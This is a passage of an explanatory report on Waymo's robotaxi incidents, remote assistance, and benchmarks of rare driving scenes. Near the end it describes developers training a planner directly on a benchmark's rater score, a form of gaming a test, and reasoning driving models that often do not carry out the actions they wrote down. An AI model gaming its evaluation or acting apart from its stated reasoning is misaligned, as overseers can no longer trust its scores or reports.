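The software had stopped correctly and sent a sensible query. Koopman notes that a driverless car can do little to recover if a remote assistant gives the wrong answer, for example by misreading a traffic light. But this car had already stopped for the school bus and would have lost almost nothing by waiting. A designer could require the car's cameras to confirm that the bus's lights were off before the car acted on such an answer. The preliminary report doesn't explain why the agent answered "No", and the NTSB has yet to determine a probable cause.

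### Why a repair may not last

The November fix changed how the software responded when it classified the car as blocking a bus. That change could not have prevented the mistake on East Oltorf Street, where the car moved because a person told it the signals were off. Waymo said the signals were out of sight in the Atlanta case, which suggests another possible cause. The three cases look the same on a bus camera, since all show a car passing a stop sign, but each needs a different repair. This is a small example of the long tail, because engineers who fix one cause will see the same violation again until they find the others.

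Koopman has suggested that Waymo may be using end-to-end learning, a single-network design from which he thinks bad behaviour is hard to remove. Engineers can't simply rewrite a rule about buses, so they have to work out which new training examples will change the behaviour, and they may add many without success. He also expects such systems to struggle with fairly rare situations that have their own rules, such as encounters with school buses.

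This is conjecture, as Koopman acknowledges, and he says he does not know what caused the incidents. The recall report gives some reason to doubt the conjecture. There, Waymo describes a distinct feature for priority vehicles, a separate change to prediction, and a fix that changed which of two aims comes first. That sounds more like software with identifiable parts. But the report also shows that a change to prediction made a previously harmless feature dangerous, so a later release could disrupt the cars' behaviour around buses again.

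Waymo has said little publicly about why violations continued after the fix. In January it cited "material improvement" and the data from the car park, which suggests it thought recognising the lights was part of the problem.

### How often people do it

School Bus Fleet (2026) reports from an annual survey of bus drivers that human drivers illegally pass stopped school buses an estimated 38.4 million times a year in the United States. Mauricio Peña, Waymo's chief safety officer, said in January that the company was confident its cars do better than people around school buses, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026).

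Testing that claim requires comparing counts made in the same way. In one Texas survey, bus drivers reported an average of 1.3 illegal passes per bus on a single day in April 2024. Austin's cameras record a little over 7,000 violations a year, or about one per bus every 13 school days, which is roughly a seventeenth of the survey's rate. The survey relies on bus drivers' own counts, which may include passes that a camera system would not treat as violations. Comparing the survey's figure for human motorists with the cameras' figure for Waymo would therefore make Waymo look far better than it was.

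Cameras in Austin record both Waymo cars and other vehicles passing stopped school buses. School Transportation News' *Intersection of Autonomous Vehicles and School Buses* reports that about one in four of the city's Waymo cars had passed a stopped school bus, against one in 263 other vehicles in the area. That ratio of about 65 to one overstates the difference, since a robotaxi drives much more than a private car. NHTSA's figures of about 2,000 cars and two million miles a week imply 1,000 miles per car each week, perhaps four times the mileage of a typical private car. Adjusting for mileage cuts the ratio to about 16 to one.

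Even that figure is rough. Many of the region's 2.1 million vehicles never go near an Austin school bus, and excluding them would lower the ratio further. The ratio would rise if the count for other vehicles covers a whole year, because Waymo's count covers only about five months. Koopman roughly estimated that Waymo's record was "perhaps 10x worse" than that of human drivers. The estimates use the same small set of violations, but in all of them Waymo did much worse than human drivers at this task in the autumn and early winter of 2025.

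Waymo responds that its cars have far fewer crashes that injure pedestrians than human drivers do. Its overall crash record can be better than people's even if its record at school buses is worse, because stopped buses make up a tiny part of all driving. A fine seems to deter most human drivers, since only 1–2% of those fined in Austin offend again. But Waymo's cars all run versions of the same software, so a fault can appear across the fleet within weeks, and a good repair can spread just as quickly.

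### NHTSA's recall query

Another Waymo car passed an Austin bus on 25 March 2026 while children were boarding, and the NTSB added the case to its investigation, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle*.

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA replaced its original inquiry with a recall query, RQ26006, to determine whether the fix was adequate and why cars had kept passing stopped school buses. The query covers 2,895 cars, nearly three quarters of the fleet Waymo owns (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*). The agency said most of the incidents it had identified happened after 17 November 2025, by which time Waymo had finished installing the fix. A recall query can lead to a new or wider recall, but it is not a finding that the fix failed.

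The fix may have reduced the rate of incidents even if most of them came after it. About nine school weeks passed between the faulty release reaching most of the fleet and the end of the repair, and about 35 more passed before the query opened. If NHTSA counted incidents up to then and the fix had done nothing, about 80% of them would have come after it. If the fix had cut the weekly rate by nearly three quarters, about half would still have come after it.

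NHTSA has kept its totals confidential, as Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) points out from the agency's filing. Reuters reported 19 violations in Austin and six in Atlanta in a story Claims Journal carried as *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), but the Austin district's count was already 19 in November 2025. If NHTSA counted all 19 of those early cases, it must also know of at least 20 later ones. News reports describe only about half a dozen later incidents in Austin, so many of the later ones would have to be incidents that neither the district nor the press had made public.

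Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had "received no citations since March". If that is right, its cars had gone about 21 school weeks in Austin without a citation. By the rule of three, the 95% upper limit on the rate would be one citation every seven weeks, about a tenth of the rate of violations in autumn 2025. This is much better evidence of improvement than the small drop in December and January, provided the district was still checking its footage and Waymo's cars were driving there as much as before.

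A company's cars can pass stopped school buses without the company being cited. The first case in Waymo's recall report, on 22 September 2025, did not lead to a citation, and where buses have no cameras, someone has to see the car and report it. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), sent in December, NHTSA asked Waymo how many times each of its cars had met a stopped school bus. With that number and a full list of incidents, the agency could calculate how often the cars failed per stopped bus they met, before and after the fix. By early December 2026 it had published neither figure, and the query was still open.

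## Waymo's robotaxis in a blackout, a flood and closed roadworks

A Waymo car passed a school bus on East Oltorf Street in Austin because a remote assistant in Michigan gave the wrong answer to its query. Remote assistance can also fail when too many cars request help at once or when a car in trouble doesn't request it. Waymo had both problems in the year after December 2025.

### What remote assistants do

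When Waymo's software has low confidence in how to proceed, it sends a specific question to remote assistance agents, who reply with advice it can use or reject. The agents do not watch the cars continuously, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). In February 2026 about 70 were on duty at any time, for 3,000 cars that drove more than four million miles a week. About half worked in Arizona and Michigan and the rest in the Philippines, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026).

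In remote driving, by contrast, a person at a distance steers and brakes. Tesla told US Senator Edward Markey that its staff can drive a robotaxi remotely at up to 10 miles an hour, according to his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators*. At Waymo, only a US-based team that handles crashes and other incidents can move a stopped car, according to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026). That team can prompt the car to move forward at 2 miles an hour, according to Particle News' summary of Waymo's letter to Markey, *Waymo Discloses Overseas Support for U.S. Robotaxis, Says Humans Don't Drive*.

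Delay matters far more when a remote agent drives the car than when they advise it. Waymo's median delay is about 150 milliseconds each way for its American centres and 250 for those abroad. At 250 milliseconds each way, a car going 30 miles an hour would travel nearly 7 metres between sending a picture to a remote driver and receiving the command to brake, not counting the driver's reaction time. Markey's office criticises Waymo for the longer delay overseas. When a car has stopped and is waiting for advice, though, a quarter of a second is trivial beside the time an agent needs to understand the scene. Koopman puts that time at tens of seconds or longer in complex cases.

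All seven companies questioned in Markey's inquiry refused to say how often their staff help the cars. The size of Waymo's staff isn't enough to work out how often they help, either. Its cars drive four million miles a week, or about 340 miles an hour for each of the 70 agents on duty. If an answer took one minute, the agents could keep up with a question every 6 miles, but they could also be idle most of the time. According to Particle News, Waymo says its software resolves most requests before a person responds, so a count of requests would overstate how much the cars need people.

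### San Francisco without traffic lights

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco. Waymo had designed its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers stop and take turns. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, but they sometimes sent a request to a human agent for confirmation before crossing. The requests spiked, the agents fell behind, and cars waited in the road.

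Passenger Michele Riva said his car kept moving in a quieter area, even with people crossing the street, but stopped at a crowded junction a minute from his destination (Mijares Torres, 2025, *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage*). He waited, spent about three minutes trying to reach customer support, and then walked home.

City officials, citing Waymo's data, counted nearly 1,600 stops of two minutes or longer (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). The city's transportation authority, SFCTA, describes more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but this figure probably counts stops, including repeated stops by the same car, because Waymo had only about 3,000 cars in all its cities. If every long stop happened at a dark signal, cars waited at least two minutes in roughly one of every five dark-signal crossings.

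People had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. According to SFCTA, at least three Waymo cars obstructed emergency services. They delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire. City dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and once waited on hold for 53 minutes, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that the mayor eventually telephoned Waymo's chief executive and asked him to clear the streets.

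Traffic would have been bad even without the robotaxis. Police had to direct traffic by hand, the rail systems cut their services and the city advised residents to stay at home. Koopman told Fortune (2025) that he saw an "operational management failure", not a fault in the cars' software. That fits Waymo's account, since a car that stopped and asked for confirmation was doing what its designers intended.

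### Why help ran short

An invented example shows how the same staff can be more than large enough on one day and far too small on another. Suppose a city has 800 robotaxis and 20 agents, and each answer takes 30 seconds, so the agents can answer 40 requests a minute. On an ordinary day each car requests help once every 40 minutes, which makes 20 requests a minute, half of what the agents can handle. If the requests come at random, more than 40 will arrive in only about one minute a month.

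When the power fails, each car reaches a dark signal every 2 minutes and asks for confirmation at one in four, or once every 8 minutes of driving. The fleet would send nearly 100 requests a minute if no car had to wait. The agents still answer 40 a minute, so they take 20 minutes to answer all 800 cars. Each car spends 8 of those minutes driving and 12 standing still.

| Situation | Driving time between requests | Time stopped per request | Cars stopped at any moment |
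|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary day | 40 minutes | 30 seconds | 10 |
| Blackout | 8 minutes | 12 minutes | 480 |
| Blackout with twice as many agents | 8 minutes | 2 minutes | 160 |
| Blackout in which each answer takes a minute | 8 minutes | 32 minutes | 640 |
| Blackout in which cars ask at one dark signal in 20 | 40 minutes | 30 seconds | 10 |

The fourth row may be the most realistic, because a scene full of stopped cars and pedestrians takes longer to understand. The order in which staff answer the cars also matters. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies automated driving, noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others, and he points out in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that staff may then need to free particular cars first. Staff who answer requests in the order they arrive will spend time on cars that cannot move until a car further back in the queue gets its answer.

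Testing a single car would not have revealed this problem. A car that crosses a dark junction correctly, occasionally asking an agent for confirmation, looks ready for a blackout. Waymo says its confirmation system worked during smaller outages, and it probably did, because the agents could keep up. A failure rate per mile is also misleading here, because each car's difficulties are not independent of the other cars'.

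Waymo's fix matches the last row of the table. Chinmay Jain, its director of product management, told a city hearing in March 2026 that Waymo can now notify the whole fleet of a regional outage, so that cars at dark lights "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance". This means nobody checks the software's judgement at those junctions. How much that check mattered depends on how often agents used to tell a car not to cross, which Waymo has not published. At the same hearing, it declined to give its ratio of agents to cars or say when it would have more capacity.

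### Deep water in San Antonio

On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road in San Antonio, Texas, where the speed limit was 40 miles an hour. Its software detected water that might be too deep to cross, but the car only slowed down before driving in. Waymo recalled 3,791 cars. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), on faster roads the cars may slow but not stop when they detect a lane that may be impassable.

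In San Antonio, Waymo's software recognised the danger of a flooded road but chose the wrong response, even though a flooded road is one of Koopman's out-of-distribution cases, which software might be expected not to recognise. The car slowed down, which is suitable for a puddle but still takes the car into deep water. The report gives no cause. Waymo's engineers may have been reluctant to let a car stop on a fast road for every patch of standing water, since a car behind might hit it.

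The report also doesn't mention any request for remote assistance. An agent who saw the water would probably have told the car to stay put, but agents see only the situations for which a car requests help.

### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo's trouble with roadworks lasted longer. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) covers the recall of 3,871 cars over the problem and lists a series of cases that spring. A second recall in November added more.

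| Date (2026) | Cases | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 11 April | 1 | In Phoenix, a car drove past signs closing a ramp and into planned freeway roadworks |
| 19 April | 5 | The same, also in Phoenix |
| 18 May | 7 | In the San Francisco Bay Area, cars drove between cones into lanes with active construction |
| 1 October to 6 November | 8 | Cars entered closed freeway lanes |
| 9 November | 3 | Cars entered freeway lanes closed off with cones |

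Waymo said that in the spring cases some cars failed to recognise the roadworks, while others gave too much priority to avoiding another hazard on the freeway and so drove between the cones. Better recognition of cones would help only with the first problem. Waymo's school bus recall and the San Antonio flood also involved software that ranked its options badly, which lidar and radar cannot fix.

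The June update addressed both causes. It improved recognition, gave roadworks a higher priority and made a car slow down if it might already be inside a closed zone. Waymo also made remote staff better able to help a car that had entered one. The company began to resume freeway service on 25 June, and by 29 June every driverless car had the new software.

Waymo's cars entered closed lanes again in the autumn. On 6 November Waymo made a further change to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", according to the new recall filing quoted in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026). Three days later, three more cars drove into a coned-off lane. On 11 November California's DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety". It cited three cars that had entered a closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame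 and one that had tried to pass police officers who were slowing traffic on Interstate 280, according to *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter).

It is hard to tell how much the June update helped. The table entries add up to 13 cases in 38 days in spring and 11 in 40 days in autumn, but Waymo restricted freeway driving for part of the spring, its fleet had grown by the autumn, and it has not published its freeway mileage. The autumn cases do show that the repair was incomplete.

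Of the 13 spring cases, 12 fell on just two days, which suggests they were not the "largely isolated incidents" Waymo called them. The cars all run much the same software, so if one mishandles a closure, others that arrive that night are likely to do the same. Waymo could also use the first car's mistake to warn the rest of the fleet within minutes.

On 19 November Waymo filed the second freeway recall, 26E086, for all 4,488 of its cars. No collisions or injuries had resulted. The same day it filed another recall over a collision in which a car had been following a police officer's directions until something briefly hid the officer from view, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Like Uber's software in Tempe, the car may have lost track of something it had already seen. Waymo had finished the repair for the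 police-direction fault on 6 November but was still working on one for the closed lanes.

### Driving less as a remedy

Waymo immediately responded to both the flood and the freeway cases by restricting where and when its cars could drive. On the day of the San Antonio incident, it used weather rules and map changes to stop sending cars where and when there was a raised risk of flooding on faster roads. For the closed lanes, it took its cars off freeways altogether, which was the only remedy in place at the end of November (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*).

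This kind of remedy works even if the engineers don't yet know the cause, and in this case it took effect across the fleet within hours. Using it also means admitting what the cars cannot do, as Google did when it told Nevada in 2012 that its cars did not operate in snow. A freeway is easy to rule out because it has fixed edges on a map.

Water is harder to avoid in this way. On 18 November 2026 a storm flooded streets in San Francisco. According to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*, Waymo had tracked the storm in advance and cut the number of cars on the road. Even so, one car blocked a flooded junction and another broke down before the company paused the service at about 11 a.m. Campbell's (2026) *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* describes several cars causing traffic jams. April's limits had applied to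 faster roads, so they may not have covered these streets.

Five days later, Waymo paused its Bay Area rides before the next storms arrived, according to ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026). Pausing is safer, but it leaves passengers without the service whenever heavy rain is forecast. NHTSA had told Waymo in May to file an amended report describing its final remedy for flooding, but there was no public sign of the report by early December.

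Narrowing the conditions in which the cars operate doesn't make the software better at driving in those that remain. It also removes some of the hardest miles from the company's record, which matters when comparing its crash rate with that of people who drive in the rain. And it depends on knowing when trouble is coming, so it would not have prevented the robotaxis' problems during the blackout.

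### More cities and more situations

In late 2025 Waymo offered driverless rides in five cities, according to CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis*. A year later it was operating in 15, according to Paoletto's *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (2026), and its fleet had grown from about 3,000 cars to nearly 4,500.

Incidents have risen partly because the fleet drives more miles. At four million miles a week, it will meet a once-in-ten-million-miles situation every two and a half weeks on average, so the rise alone does not show that the cars are getting worse.

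Waymo's engineers evidently still encounter surprises after more than 200 million miles, though the earlier example implies that they should have run out of them by now. In that example, a car faced 10,000 kinds of rare situation, and each tenfold cut in failures took 23 million test miles, which Waymo's fleet now drives in less than six weeks. Some situations must be far rarer than those in the example, some repairs do not hold, and each new city adds situations that the fleet could not have met elsewhere.

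Koopman gives examples from his city, Pittsburgh. Residents put chairs in the street to reserve parking spaces, and drivers turning left at a light expect to go before the oncoming traffic. He also lists Halloween, the first day of school and road closures for foot races. Driving in Phoenix does little to prepare the software for any of these situations.

On 4 July 2026, more than 100,000 people watched fireworks on San Francisco's waterfront. As they left, Waymo's cars blocked junctions, and some people were stuck for more than three hours, according to Small (2026), in *Waymo Has Nearly 4,000 Cars on the Road*. At least two cars drove over exploding fireworks, and one of them caught fire. Waymo's notice about power cuts would not have helped, since the traffic lights were working. As in December, one event affected many cars in the same place at the same time, and a larger fleet exposes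 more cars to such an event.

### A driver made of software and people

Koopman concludes that in today's robotaxis, the computer does most of the driving and people supply common sense for the edge cases. He doesn't object to this, provided companies admit that remote assistants are part of the safety system. He sets four conditions for it to work, and Waymo's record includes an example relevant to each.

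| Koopman's condition | Where it failed, or might fail |
|---|---|
| The car knows when to ask for help | San Antonio, where the recall report mentions no request before the car entered the water |
| The assistant understands the scene, including what led up to it | Possibly Phoenix, where the closure signs were already behind the cars when they reached the roadworks |
| The assistant has the time and the control to solve the problem | San Francisco, where agents could not reach all the cars in time |
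| The assistant rarely makes mistakes | East Oltorf Street, where the car acted on a wrong answer |

Koopman's claim that every robotaxi incident in the news is, in a real sense, a failure of one of the four is too sweeping. If a car has recognised the cones and drives between them to avoid something else, the most direct remedy is to give it a better order of priorities, not to have it call for help.

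Waymo, by contrast, says that the software is the driver and may reject the advice agents give it. Markey's office points out that East Oltorf Street shows this veto does not always work. Smith raises the opposite possibility, that a car might reject every suggestion an agent makes and stay where it is.

Waymo and Koopman disagree most about what would happen if the human help stopped, and the blackout came close to testing that. Waymo can point to the more than 7,000 junctions its cars crossed, many presumably without a human answering. Koopman can point to the cars that stood in the road until someone answered or towed them, which protected the passengers but not the person waiting for the ambulance.

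Smith thinks the answer could change how the cars are classified. The standard scale of driving automation, published by the engineering body SAE International, runs from 0 to 5. Waymo describes its cars as level 4, which means the system must reach a safe state without a person's help. At level 3, a person must be ready to take over. Smith says a car that pauses in a live traffic lane to wait for advice, which a human driver would not do, arguably belongs at level 3.

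Koopman also asks whether companies can run these services with few enough assistants to make money. The invented city would need nearly 50 assistants, not 20, to keep up with the blackout, and about 40 of them would have nothing to do on an ordinary day. The alternative is to let the cars ask for help less often, which is reasonable at a dark traffic light because the law already gives drivers a simple rule. There is no such rule for when a flooded road is too deep to drive through, so a car that asks less often there has to recognise when its own judgement is unreliable. Koopman considers that problem far from solved.

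## Tests built from rare road scenes

Waymo learned from cars already in service that they had trouble with school buses and closed freeway lanes. Engineers would rather find such failures by testing the software on a collection of rare situations before it carries passengers, but dangerous events hardly ever appear in driving data.

### The curse of rarity

Nearly all driving data records uneventful driving, so it holds little information about the rare events that matter most, which makes driving systems harder to train and test. Liu and Feng (2024) call this difficulty the "curse of rarity" in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*.

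A neural network learns in small steps. In each step, the training program adjusts the network to do better on a batch of examples. If one scene in a million is dangerous and each batch holds 1,000 scenes, about 999 steps in 1,000 include no dangerous scene, and the other step has one among 999 ordinary scenes. Over a very long run the steps still average out to the right adjustment, but any single step is mostly noise. Liu and Feng prove that, under simplifying assumptions, the variance of a step (a measure of this noise) is at least a million times higher than if the program ignored the ordinary scenes.

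The main assumption is that the network learns nothing about danger from ordinary scenes, which is only roughly true. Engineers can also train a network on rare examples more often. According to Liu and Feng, such methods usually work when the ratio of common to rare examples is below 1,000 to one, but in safety-critical driving it often exceeds a million to one.

Testing is also hard, because measuring a car's safety on ordinary roads would take hundreds of millions of miles of driving. Better software makes both training and testing harder, since a safer car has fewer failures per mile to learn from or count.

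Liu and Feng think the phrase "long tail" wrongly draws attention to the shape of the distribution of dangerous events, when what matters is how rare those events are. But the shape matters too, because 10 kinds of failure are far quicker to repair than 10,000 with the same overall failure rate.

### Two collections of rare scenes

*nuReasoning* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) started with more than 100,000 half-minute clips from the cars of Motional, a self-driving company. An AI model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, used the front-camera images to score each clip from 1 (routine driving) to 10 (extreme danger). A clip with an unusual object scored high only if the object changed what the car did, for example by making it brake or give way.

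Human experts checked the clips that scored 5 or more and confirmed that 82% were rare and significant. The team kept 20,000 clips and reserved 1,000 of them for a private test. Each clip covers the 10 seconds before and after the moment that required a driving decision.

Most of these scenes are fairly mild. About 81% scored 5 or 6, scores that require a clear reaction from the car but no imminent conflict. Only 0.4%, or about 80 clips, scored 9 or 10. The filter may miss some important failures, because a car that does not detect a hazard does not react to it, and the AI model could then score the clip as routine.

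Gemini models also drafted the labels, which describe what the car did, why, and how risky the alternatives would have been. Experts agreed with 85% of the drafts about decisions and 76% of those about alternatives. They corrected the errors and dropped cases that remained ambiguous.

*Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (Wagner, Taş and colleagues, 2026) introduces a smaller set, KITScenes LongTail, made of 1,000 nine-second scenes from south-west Germany. The team looked for road closures, accidents, roadworks and bad weather, and added situations that are scarce in nuScenes, a widely used older collection. Night driving counted as rare because about 88% of nuScenes was recorded by day. Overtaking at more than 100 kilometres an hour also counted, because speeds in nuScenes only reach about 60.

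Each scene in the German set has three reference paths, chosen from five types. A path like the expert driver's gets 10 points, the right manoeuvre at the wrong speed gets 7, and a reasonable path that ignores the instruction gets 4. Leaving the road gets 1 and crashing gets 0. A model's plan gets the score of the path it most resembles, with deductions for a poor match or jerky driving. A plan that resembles none of them gets 3.5 before any deduction for jerkiness.

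### How driving models score

Both sets test planners, programs that turn camera images and other data into a path for the next few seconds. Huang and colleagues score plans out of 100, with heavy penalties for causing a collision or leaving the road. Their own planner did best, with 73. On Wagner and colleagues' set, Alpamayo 2, a planner that writes out its reasoning, got the highest score, 5.06 out of 10. Its median score was only 3.5.

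The German scale is strict. When the team reduced the expert's own driving to simple steering and speed commands, the result scored only 5.9.

Three planners took both tests.

| Planner | nuReasoning, out of 100 | KITScenes LongTail, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 55.7 | 3.3 |
| AutoVLA | 59.1 | 3.1 |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 50.5 | 4.7 |

Of the three planners, Alpamayo 1.5 came last on the American test and first on the German one. Huang and colleagues had trained the other two on nuReasoning's own clips, but none of the three had been trained on the German scenes. The tests also use different scoring rules, but the reversal suggests that training on similar recordings accounts for much of a planner's score.

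Liu and Feng hope that models able to reason will need fewer examples of danger, much as people learn to drive in under 100 hours. Wagner and colleagues found that reasoning-based driving models mostly did better than the others on rare scenes, but often did not act on what they had written. Alpamayo 2 carried out all of its written actions in only 14% of scenes. For eight of the ten reasoning models, turning the written actions directly into a path improved the plans. Similarly, the software in Waymo's car in San Antonio detected the deep water and drove in anyway.

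### Average scores can hide added dangers

The simplest way to score a plan is by its average distance from the path the recorded driver took. But if that driver stopped two metres behind a lorry, a plan that stops four metres behind it and a plan that touches its bumper get the same score.

*WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how Waymo searched 6.4 million miles of driving for rare scenes. Software picked out 0.1% of the miles, and human reviewers kept about 30% of those, leaving 0.03%. At that rate, a fleet driving four million miles a week would cover about 1,200 such miles.

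In each scene, trained raters scored three possible paths from 0 to 10. A planner's path gets the score of a rated path if it stays close to that path, and loses points quickly if it strays. This method allows for more than one good way to drive, but the score never falls below 4, even if the planner turns right when every rated path turns left.

In *Is Your Trajectory Displacement Safe in Long-tail?* (June 2026), Sun, Zheng and colleagues proposed a different measure, FluidTest. For 151 of Waymo's scenes, they showed people the planner's path and the recorded driver's path on the camera images and asked whether the planner's path added a danger that the driver's path did not have.

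AI agents then sorted each added danger into one of 32 kinds that the team had derived from California's driver handbook. The kinds include collision risks, failures to give way, poor use of lanes and low-quality driving. One agent proposed a kind, another checked it against a chart of yes-or-no questions about the scene, and a third reviewed the result. People decided the cases that the agents could not resolve.

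The team tested its own planner, VMA, and two others, RAP and a version of Poutine that it had rebuilt from the published description.

| Planner | Average distance from the driver's path | Scenes with no added collision danger | Scenes with no added danger of any kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poutine | 2.44 m | 83% | 35% |
| VMA | 2.46 m | 84% | 47% |
| RAP | 2.62 m | 91% | 49% |

Poutine stayed closest to the recorded driver on average but added a danger in 65% of scenes, more than RAP or VMA. RAP strayed furthest from the recorded driver but added a danger in the fewest scenes, about 21 fewer than Poutine. It did so in only about three fewer scenes than VMA, a difference that could easily be chance.

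Low-quality driving was the most common problem, and Poutine added a collision danger in 17% of scenes, so the 65% is not the share of plans that would lead to a crash.

High marks from Waymo's raters did not rule out added dangers either. In the highest of ten score bands, 40% of plans added one. In one scene, the recorded driver yielded to a cyclist, but a plan that failed to yield got a perfect 10 because the best-rated reference path also failed to yield.

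Sun and colleagues also argue that their measure identifies scenes that are hard for every planner. Poutine added a danger in 73% of the scenes where RAP did, while the two planners' worst tenths of scenes by rater score overlapped by 25%. This comparison favours FluidTest, because Poutine added a danger in more than half of all scenes, so chance alone would produce an overlap of over 50%. For two random tenths, the chance overlap is 10%.

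### Simulating danger more often than it occurs

A set of rare scenes can show that a planner fails, but not how often it would fail on the road. Engineers can estimate that rate with a statistical method called importance sampling. They simulate traffic in which dangerous events happen much more often than in reality, then weight each result to correct for the difference. Liu and Feng (2022) point out in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* that the hard part is choosing which probabilities to change and by how much.

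The estimated crash rate over *n* simulated trips is

(1/*n*) × Σ *c*ᵢ × *P*(*x*ᵢ)/*Q*(*x*ᵢ)

Here *x*ᵢ is what happens in trip *i*, and *c*ᵢ is 1 if the car crashes and 0 otherwise. *P* is the probability of those events in real traffic, and *Q* is their probability in the simulation.

Suppose another driver cuts in sharply on one trip in 10,000, and the software crashes the car in one in ten of those cases and never otherwise. The true crash rate is one in 100,000 trips. An ordinary simulation of 1,000 trips would probably contain no cut-in.

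Now suppose the engineers make the other driver cut in on half of the simulated trips. In 1,000 trips there are about 500 cut-ins and 50 crashes. Each crash has a weight of 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002, so the 50 crashes add up to 0.01. Dividing by 1,000 trips gives 0.00001, or one crash in 100,000 trips. This estimate would typically be off by about 14%, and an ordinary simulation would need more than five million trips to be as accurate.

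The method works best when the engineers already know which situations are dangerous. A trip without a cut-in has a weight of about 2. A crash on one such trip would raise the estimate from one crash in 100,000 trips to about one in 500.

Complex traffic causes a further problem, because a trip's weight is the product of one factor for each decision whose odds the engineers have changed. Suppose they raise the chance of a manoeuvre from 10% to 20% at each decision. By a standard rule of thumb for estimating an average, 1,000 trips are worth about 550 ordinary trips if each includes ten such decisions, but only about two if each includes 100. According to Liu and Feng, this is why most such tests had covered only simple scenarios.

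In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (*Nature*, 2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues trained virtual drivers to create dangerous situations for the car being tested. According to Mcity, the University of Michigan's test centre, the team removed the long stretches of normal driving from the training data and kept moments that demanded action, such as another driver running a red light. If the virtual drivers behave abnormally only at such moments, few decisions need a weight and the estimate stays stable.

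Feng and colleagues tested a real automated car on motorway and city test tracks, with virtual vehicles around it. They reported that the method made testing 1,000 to 100,000 times faster without biasing the result. At the top of that range, 1,000 test miles would be equivalent to 100 million ordinary ones. That applies only to the dangers in the traffic model, since weighting the results cannot make the model more realistic.

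*OpenLongTail* (2026), a later paper, simulates a wider range of danger. It uses AI to generate camera footage of rare events, adds the footage to a planner's training data, and then tests the planner in a simulation where it drives the car continuously. The planner therefore has to deal with the consequences of its own mistakes, unlike in a test that scores a single plan. Two versions of the planner had the same collision rates, 5.6% overall and 12.5% at complex junctions, with no collisions in the scenes involving cyclists, unusual vehicles or roadworks. One crash in eight scenes would give 12.5%, so the test may have been too small to show a difference between the two versions.

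### Can developers rehearse the list?

Once a list of rare scenes is public, developers can train on it until it no longer represents the unexpected. They can also train a system directly to score well on the test. Xu and colleagues report that Poutine's developers made a marked gain on Waymo's test by using the raters' score as the training reward. Sun and colleagues tested a rebuilt version of Poutine, so their results do not show whether that training causes the added dangers.

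Yoo, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Driving Research Requires a Community-Driven Data Paradigm*, found 647 papers that introduced new real-world driving datasets between 2012 and 2026, but most research relies on a handful of them. When they ran the driving model Alpamayo 1.5 on two neglected datasets, from northern Europe and India, it misread traffic lights and misjudged which road users mattered most. They give examples of these failures but no failure rate.

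Organizers usually keep the test hidden, as DARPA did with its desert route. Waymo withholds the labels for its test scenes, nuReasoning includes 1,000 private clips, and Sun and colleagues plan to score planners on a private set of scenes that changes over time. Changing the scenes matters because developers can learn from repeated attempts. Suppose a team submits 20 equally good versions of a planner to a fixed test of 151 scenes, and each version has a 50% chance of passing any scene. If their results were independent, the best version would score about 57% or 58% by luck alone.

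Hidden scenes can still closely resemble the training data, as in NIST's speech tests. Huang and colleagues' planner scored 53 on nuReasoning after training on an older collection, and 65 after training on nuReasoning's own clips. Yoo and colleagues suggest using failures on neglected datasets to decide what to record next, which would keep moving the test towards what the models handle badly.

### What the tests leave out

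A simulation can contain only situations that its makers thought of and its software can depict. For *Agent-driven Long-tail Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (2026), annotators listed about 80 kinds of rare situation from their own driving experience. The team then dropped those that its simulator could not show properly, such as snow-covered roads, potholes and small debris, leaving just over 50.

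Recorded scenes are a partial solution because nobody has to imagine them in advance. Waymo's collection includes a flock of birds and a falling scooter. But someone still has to decide what to search for, and the recordings cover only places where the cars have driven.

Some failures also take too long to appear in a short clip, or involve too many cars, as in San Francisco's blackout. A five-second plan can't show whether a car will wait for a school bus until the bus turns off its lights.

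### Whose judgement the labels record

These tests also depend on human judgement. In Sun and colleagues' study, the project's three labellers agreed on 79% of scenes, while two outsiders were less consistent. The team says that examples and training would help, which is plausible, since two of its three labellers had also been inconsistent at first. But agreement after training shows only that people have learned the same standard, which may itself be too strict or too lenient.

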